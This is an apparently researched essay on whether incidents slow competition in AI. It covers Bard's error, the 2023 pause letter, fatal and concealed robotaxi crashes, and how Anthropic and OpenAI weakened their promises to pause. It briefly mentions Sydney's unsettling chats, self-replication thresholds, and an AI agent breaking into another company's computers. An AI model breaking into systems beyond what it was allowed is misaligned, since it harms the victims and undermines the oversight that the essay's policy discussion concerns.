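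Google's advertisement for Bard included a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken one in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris that many viewers thought lacked substance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 8% of its market value that day, or roughly $100 billion.

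Investors were probably punishing Google for being late, although people often say they punished it for rushing out a demonstration. A wrong answer about a telescope could hardly have cut Alphabet's future profits by $100 billion, so investors must have changed their minds about something bigger, most likely whether Google could defend its position in search now that Microsoft had a working product. If so, the error mattered because it suggested that Google was further behind than they had thought.

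Within about a week of Microsoft's event, the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that its demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's financial report. The Sydney conversations followed. Microsoft's shares slipped that week, but their largest one-day fall was much smaller than Alphabet's had been. In May, when Google presented a long list of AI products at its conference, Alphabet's shares rose about 4% in a day.

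That pattern fits investors worrying that Google was late better than it fits them objecting to haste, but the companies' market shares could also explain it. Google handled around 90% of the world's searches and Bing about 3%, so any disruption threatened Google and gave Microsoft a chance, whichever of them was faster or more careful. The error, the Paris event and Microsoft's launch also reached investors within two days of one another, so nobody can separate their effects properly. And as the research on air disasters found, share prices can overreact to frightening news. By mid-May, Alphabet's share price was above its level before the error.

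Google's executives had been under orders to move faster since December, and the fall in the share price gave them no reason to slow down. In March, two members of the team that reviewed Google's AI products recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it was not ready. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had missed.

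Google released Bard to some users on 21 March, about six weeks after announcing it. It called Bard an experiment and restricted access, which it attributed to those internal debates. The objections therefore had some effect on how Google released Bard, though they did not stop it. On 10 May, the company dropped the waiting list, opened Bard in about 180 countries and introduced a stronger underlying model, PaLM 2. Google had promised in February to widen access within weeks, and it had been preparing for the May conference since before the demonstration error. The error does not seem to have delayed Bard much, if at all.

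### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

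The early signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. More than 1,000 people signed within days, and more than 30,000 eventually did. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described the awkward coincidence that reports of those cuts spread just as the letter did.

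The letter's signatories wanted a joint slowdown but could only appeal to each developer separately. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that he did not see how a pause could work without governments. Altman agreed that the field needed more caution, but said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Aleksander Madry, an AI policy researcher at MIT quoted in The Edge Singapore, predicted that the letter would "change nothing" and thought it distracted from more realistic problems.

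Outsiders could not have checked whether a new model would break the proposed six-month limit on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing power it had used. Developers also had reasons to refuse the limit even if they trusted each other to comply. OpenAI would have had to let its competitors catch up, and they could have matched GPT-4 but not surpassed it.

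Altman's statement suggests that OpenAI may have met the letter's central request without agreeing to it. According to Roose, OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had begun training a new flagship model. But the competition in spring 2023 was mostly over products, which the requested pause did not cover. By late September, OpenAI had released a phone app, a version of ChatGPT for businesses and a voice feature, all built on models it already had.

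Other developers also continued to train and release models. In May, Microsoft (2023) said real-world testing had allowed it to offer Bing to more people. The same month, Google revealed that it was training Gemini, which it hoped would surpass GPT-4, although the signatories had asked it not to train such a model. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could download and use for free. Several companies also promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in September Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks that later became common.

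Among the signatories, Bengio and Russell spent the summer pressing for regulation, including in testimony to the US Senate. Musk, by contrast, had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. His signature was easy to dismiss because a new developer benefits when the leaders stop. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released language models in April, but they were so much weaker than GPT-4 that he had not broken any promise.

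ChatGPT did go offline that spring, but only in Italy. On 20 March, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some customers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 31 March. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service four weeks later. OpenAI had competitors in Italy as it did elsewhere, but in Italy it also faced an order backed by the threat of a fine.

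### Did the incidents speed up the race?

The dates mostly count against the idea that incidents accelerated this race, which would mean that companies moved faster after them than they had already planned to. Google declared its code red in December 2022, and by January it had more than 20 products scheduled and lower safety standards for some of them. Sydney's conversations and Bard's mistake came later, in February. Galactica came before ChatGPT, but there is no sign that it made any company hurry.

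Accounts from inside the companies also point to competition. Walker told Google's review panel that releasing AI was the company's priority. In March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace emailed colleagues that the first company to introduce a product in a new field wins in the long term, and that its head start is sometimes only a matter of weeks. According to the 15 current and former employees and the internal documents behind the New York Times investigation, ChatGPT's surprising success made the companies more willing to take risks. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the industry, republished a statement that likewise said ChatGPT's release had probably pushed others to deploy.

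A rival's good product later caused the same alarm without an incident. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI, the company that had caused the first one, because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. He promised staff a new model within a week.

ChatGPT's success is only part of the explanation. Nadella had set Microsoft's plans in motion in the summer of 2022, months before the public saw ChatGPT, and the trials in India were already under way. The private demonstration of GPT-4 seems to have influenced Microsoft first. ChatGPT's popularity then made the competition more frantic and brought Google into it.

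The contrast between Tay and Sydney also exaggerates the effect of competition, since Microsoft might have kept Sydney running even if ChatGPT had flopped. Tay was a small experiment that Microsoft could easily abandon, whereas Bing was an established product and its new chatbot was central to the company's strategy. Tay broadcast racist messages to the public, while Sydney mostly unnerved people in conversations they had started. Microsoft could plausibly fix Sydney by limiting the length of those conversations, but nothing so simple would have fixed Tay.

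Incidents may still have contributed indirectly. Executives at other companies had learned from Tay that releasing a chatbot too early could humiliate them. Sydney gave them reason to think that a company whose chatbot made the front page of The New York Times for disturbing behavior could limit it for a few weeks and end up with more users. In his email a few weeks later, Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. Nothing shows that he had Sydney in mind, but Microsoft had just shown its own employees that it could fix a chatbot after release.

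The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a more direct connection. Mollman quotes him as astonished that Microsoft could have known about the problem in November and "powered through", forcing Google to give up its caution. If Microsoft had delayed Bing because of the Indian complaints, Google might have taken longer over Bard, but it would still have faced ChatGPT, which had already prompted its code red. Tay had made large companies wary of releasing chatbots, but by March 2023 a stranger and more widely publicised failure had led only to about six weeks of shorter conversations. On this evidence, the better explanation is that ChatGPT's success accelerated the race and the incidents failed to slow it.

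## Driverless cars after crashes, 2018 to 2026

Driverless cars are a harder test than chatbots of whether incidents slow an AI race. Their prototypes have injured and killed people in public, and a state can withdraw a company's permission to use its roads. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, could release chatbots without asking a regulator first, and the chatbots' failures in early 2023 caused no physical injuries.

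### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a driverless test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was still a prototype, and Uber carried no passengers in its test cars. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it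 not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Emergency braking therefore depended on the employee behind the wheel, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the employee's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber had put two people in each test car, but in autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying the company "unfortunately did not make safety the top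 priority".

Uber sent cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to seek a permit. Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing.

The day after the crash, Uber stopped its road tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state a week later, but the company had already stopped. Uber returned to public roads on 20 December, with two people in each car. The crash held Uber back for much longer than this official nine-month pause. When the NTSB published its findings 11 months after Uber's return, the company was still driving only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

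Some of Uber's rivals suspended their tests after the crash, while others continued. Toyota suspended its American road tests to give its test drivers time to recover emotionally, and set no date for resuming (AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death*, 2018). Nvidia, which supplied some of Uber's technology, stopped its tests worldwide a week after the crash, and its shares fell 7.8% that day (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident*, 2018). Boston officials asked another developer, nuTonomy, to suspend its tests (The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*), but it was back on the city's roads within weeks. Ford and General Motors (GM) told Gardner Business Media that their programmes would continue unchanged (*Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*), and BMW told AFP much the same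 (*Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death*).

Investors soon committed more money to driverless cars. In May, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, GM's driverless car company. In August, Toyota invested $500 million in Uber itself, and the two companies agreed to develop self-driving cars together. California's rules for testing with nobody at the wheel took effect as planned, two weeks after Herzberg's death, and in October the state gave the first permit for such testing to Alphabet's Waymo (Hawkins, 2018).

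Uber gave up developing its own driverless cars in December 2020, when it transferred its driverless unit to a competitor, Aurora, in return for shares and invested another $400 million in Aurora. The crash had set the unit back nearly three years, but the unit was also expensive, Uber had never made an annual profit from its operations, and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for rides. Any one of these might have been enough to make Uber part with the unit. In 2025 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

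### Cruise's crash and what regulators heard about it

By 2023, Cruise and Waymo were competing in San Francisco. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed both to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

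On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise presented ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver.

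Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the CPUC. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Managers had intended to play the whole video without explaining it, but in three meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. The lawyers could not establish which video Cruise had played for the DMV, and they did not interview the regulators, so the findings rely mostly on employees' accounts.

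Cruise stopped driverless rides in every city, and its chief executive resigned (OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). The company also cut 24% of its staff, Carscoops reported. The Justice Department and the financial regulator opened inquiries (Fortune, 2024).

The effect of the crash is hard to separate from that of the concealment, because the DMV learned at the same time that the car had dragged someone and that Cruise had left this out. The DMV suspended Cruise on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, and either ground might have been legally sufficient.

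Two facts suggest that the concealment made the punishment much heavier. The DMV only reduced Cruise's fleet after the collision with the fire engine, which Cruise had not hidden. Cruise also addressed the technical fault fairly quickly, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision, but it still had no driverless service a year later. However, dragging an injured woman is much worse than hitting a fire engine, and the DMV might well have suspended Cruise even if it had been open. A reasonable reading is that the crash alone could have taken Cruise off the road for a time, while the concealment made its return much slower and led to its leaders losing their jobs.

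Cruise was later penalized for its disclosures rather than its cars' driving. In November 2024, it admitted that it had filed a false report with federal regulators and paid $500,000. Settlements with the federal road safety agency and the California Public Utilities Commission brought the total to about $2.1 million.

That was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that investors had put into Cruise since 2016 (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money required and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not mention the crash, but competition had become harder partly because Waymo had grown while Cruise spent more than a year without a driverless service.

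A driverless car company can close for lack of funding even without an incident. Argo AI, another leading developer, had no comparable scandal but closed in October 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

### Where Waymo and Tesla expanded

Waymo kept growing after both crashes. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's request that the CPUC reverse its approval for all robotaxis, but Waymo kept its permission.

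The table's weekly ride figures for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and those for 2026 come from Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). CBS News listed Waymo's cities in November 2025, and Potter (2026) counted them a year later in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date | Waymo | Tesla |
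|---|---|---|
| October 2018, 7 months after Uber's crash | First California permit to test without a driver | No robotaxi service |
| May 2023, 5 months before Cruise's crash | 10,000 rides a week | No robotaxi service |
| April 2025, 18 months after Cruise's crash | 250,000 rides a week | No robotaxi service |
| November 2025 | Service in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta | Service in Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in each car |
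| Autumn 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week; 15 metropolitan areas | Cybercab launched in Austin |

Cruise's absence probably helped Waymo in San Francisco, where the two had competed for the same passengers. It is less clear that Cruise's absence made Waymo expand faster. Waymo had permission to serve the whole city before the crash, and it also grew in Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to The Verge, Waymo's total miles without a driver rose from 7.1 million in the data it released in December 2023 to 22.2 million by June 2024, of which only 5.9 million were in San Francisco.

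Tesla had no robotaxis to expand after either crash. It sold cars with driver assistance, and one of its customers died while using that system in California five days after Herzberg's death. A year later, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, and it still used human drivers that November, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Federal regulators opened an investigation the day after Tesla launched its purpose-built Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Tesla's technical delays seem to explain its timetable better than anything that happened to Uber or Cruise.

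### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quoted California state senator Dave Cortese, who thought the company was taking a tremendous risk by growing as fast as it could.

In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the problem. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city.

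On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It pointed out that the new incidents had happened after Waymo's corrections, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Comet airliner had also returned to service before its actual fault was fixed.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority (Kelety, 2026, in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This pause was unilateral, but Waymo gave up fairly little. It kept its service on city streets, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, and the Los Angeles Times described it as virtually the undisputed leader in robotaxis. Another car entering a construction zone in Phoenix would also have weakened its case for returning to freeways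 in California. A company with a close rival on the same roads might have continued freeway rides wherever they were still allowed.

Other companies did not stop. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Aurora, which owns Uber's former self-driving unit, had recently announced plans for 200 more driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. Aurora announced them after a federal exemption made such trucks easier to run, so there is no reason to think it was responding to Waymo's troubles.

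Waymo's safety record is strong by its own figures. In September, it reported 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles over more than 270 million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles. But Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmark, so its own comparison does not show how its cars perform there. The November incidents injured nobody, so they would not have changed the figures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist quoted by Infobae, argues that totals like these can understate unusual failures. The DMV acted on a particular failure that kept happening, which Waymo's good average did not address.

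### Permits, costs and physical evidence

Uber and Cruise left the robotaxi business after their crashes, yet Waymo was giving about 50 times as many rides in September 2026 as in May 2023. The incidents pushed out or restricted individual firms, but driverless cars still spread. How far this pattern applies to chatbots depends on what caused it.

Permits explain much of what happened to Cruise. California makes developers test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to serve the public. Rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). The DMV can therefore stop one company, or bar it from one type of road, in a day and without a new law. This slows that company sharply but not the race, because its competitors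 keep their permits.

Permits explain only some of the pauses. Arizona had not required a permit, and Uber stopped testing there before the state ordered it to. Waymo stopped freeway rides in states that had not asked it to. Both companies risked being blamed for a second incident if they continued.

The routine approval process may slow the whole field more than incidents do. According to Waymo's request to the CPUC, the DMV approved the company's expansion into more of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. The CPUC approved the accompanying safety plan almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo's freeway pause that year had lasted less than three months. Chatbot developers in 2023 faced no such approval process. Italy's order to OpenAI was the closest equivalent to a withdrawn permit, and it applied only after the product was in use.

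Costs affected which companies could return after a suspension. A robotaxi company has to pay for cars, depots and staff even when it earns nothing, so a long suspension can make its owner unwilling to keep funding it. In California, the number of companies with permits to test with a driver has fallen from 58 to 36, according to the California State Assembly, and Argo's closure showed that a company can leave for lack of money alone. But these costs also protect a company that pauses briefly, since a competitor needs months to put cars in a new city. Chatbot users can switch the same day, so a chatbot maker has more reason to fear even a short pause, although it may find it easier to resume.

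Crashes also leave better evidence. They have a victim, a place and usually a recording, and since 2021 federal rules have required driverless car operators to report any contact with a person, vehicle or property. The NTSB could work out what Uber's software had detected at each moment. Cruise's omission lasted only days because another agency knew about the dragging. By contrast, Gupta's complaint about Sydney sat on a public forum for months before journalists noticed it. An agent's break-in to another company's computers is closer to a car crash in this respect, because the victim has its own records.

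## Why developers weakened their promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

California can stop a robotaxi company in a day by suspending its permit. No American regulator had that kind of power over AI developers in 2023, so some developers wrote rules for stopping themselves. A safety framework is a published document that sets out the safeguards a developer will require as its models become more capable. Sometimes the developer also promises to pause if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted frameworks in 2023 and later loosened them to account for what careless rivals might do.

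### Stopping points set in advance

Safety frameworks let a company decide in advance when it would stop. Stopping is harder once a dangerous model is nearly finished, because the company has already spent the money and its rivals may be only weeks behind. If several companies chose similar limits, each could also expect the others to stop at about the same point, which would ease the prisoner's dilemma in which each keeps going for fear that the others will.

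Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic ranked models by AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US levels for handling dangerous microbes, and put the models available at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

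Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could increase its models' capabilities faster than it could meet the safety rules for them.

Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months, and each time the effective computing power behind a model had quadrupled. The tests would give a warning well before the real danger point, so that a model could not pass one test and become dangerous before the next. If a model set off the warning and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, training would resume only once the protections were in place. Anthropic would also stop offering a model to new customers if it turned out to be more capable than the tests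 had shown. An incident could therefore lead to a halt only if it revealed a dangerous ability, and not because of bad behaviour alone.

Anthropic expected competition to test its promise to pause. It said in a footnote that it would not use other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own. If other models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly for disaster, and only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

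OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, under which the company would score the danger each model still posed after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop one further only if the score was "high" or lower.

Both companies could rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, but no outsider could block one.

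### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It argued that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, find that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the rival's. OpenAI kept a stricter rule for "critical" abilities, such as carrying out AI research with no human help. It would halt further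 development of a model with such abilities until it had worked out adequate safeguards, although the clause about rivals also mentions critical systems.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. The clause makes a rival's recklessness a reason to relax safeguards, when it should be a warning. Being more protective than the least careful developer is a low standard, and it falls whenever that developer lowers its own. Meeting the conditions in public would be embarrassing, which offers some protection, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

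### Anthropic's duty to pause becomes an option

Anthropic began loosening its rules in October 2024, when it doubled the interval between its regular tests to six months. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without defining those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined the abilities that would require level 4, but not the detailed warning tests. Its central promise was still in place in May 2025, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

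On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is controlling the danger well, and Anthropic is not yet doing as well. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless. A binding promise would matter most in that case, because a developer with a large lead can be careful without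 falling behind.

In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The February version also introduced requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to get approval from the board and the Trust if it relies heavily on rivals' dangerous models to justify going ahead.

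Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a separate post. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The government had not followed with rules, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. Some protections were also more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

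Company representatives emphasized competition more when they spoke to journalists. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

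Of these reasons, only the argument about competitors supports dropping the promise to pause. If tests are ambiguous, a developer can assume the model is dangerous, as Anthropic said it had been doing. If a safeguard is impossible today, the original policy meant a long pause, and Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that higher safety levels might need research breakthroughs.

The timing also looks suspicious. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic was fairly open about the connection, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

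Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This loss of trust could do lasting damage, because a joint slowdown that nobody could enforce would require developers to believe one another's promises.

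Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, as he expected he would want to. The 2023 policy was also meant to stop Anthropic from acting on a later change of mind, but Anthropic could always change the policy.

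### What a pause would cost the company

Much of the public evidence about the incentives against pausing comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus is useful because companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, but the evidence is lopsided because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published nothing equivalent.

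Managers know that customers can quickly switch to a better model. Wang and Soni (2026), who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that no company can stay among the leaders without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. Complaints about data retention and a seasonal dip may also have contributed. Revenue still rose 45% in three months, so this is strong evidence of what managers fear but weak evidence that a few weeks' delay would do much harm.

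Anthropic has also committed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of that spending, according to The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz. One set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $4.3 billion in fees during a six-week pause. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers pay for what they use, but many of the company's costs are fixed, so slow growth could make it harder to pay its debts.

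That money would not all be wasted, because computers that are not training a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments. Anthropic also held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The contracts are well documented, but no evidence shows that they have changed a particular decision about safety. However, the governance commitments in the February 2026 policy include nothing like the 2023 promise to keep enough money available for a pause, which suggests that the contracts may have had some influence.

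A planned stock-market listing gives managers another reason to avoid delays. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) said the two companies were competing to list first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value its shares less for that reason. In September, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing.

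Investors, however, appeared to welcome an actual delay. On 30 November, less than a month after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general release.

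Investors may have approved of the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Such a breakthrough would suggest that its technology was powerful as well as dangerous. The company had also already sold its shares, so the episode does not show what it would have done while it still needed buyers. The evidence on whether stock market listings discourage pauses is therefore mixed, and the one direct test counts against the idea that they do.

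### Employees, testers and investors

Employees who own shares lose money if a safety warning lowers the share price. Anthropic's employees also have a special class of voting shares, which Mowshowitz says they hold almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An employee who doesn't care about personal wealth may still want the share price to rise so that a charity receives more.

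This incentive could silence staff or make them more sympathetic to releasing a model, but the evidence that it does so is weak. Some staff have spoken publicly about safety, though those who kept quiet are much harder to count. While Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI could kill humans within ten years at more than 10%. Another employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

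Departure agreements can silence former employees more directly. OpenAI's agreements used to bar many of them from criticising the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up enforcing most of these terms in May 2024, after they became public. Anthropic's 2026 policy rules out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also allows staff to disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause, which matters because a secret agreement also hides the reason for someone's silence. Departure agreements are the clearest case of a company restricting criticism, but nobody can say how many warnings they have prevented.

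Competition shortens testing, which can make a pause less likely because managers and officials see less evidence of danger when testers have less time to find it. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews, but the firmest evidence is about how it tests. In its framework, OpenAI says it needs automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional, slower expert studies to check them. Automated tests can be quicker without being worse, so this shows that the release schedule influenced the method, but not that safety suffered. Anthropic gave the opposite reason for testing less often in 2024, saying that more time between tests would avoid rushed work.

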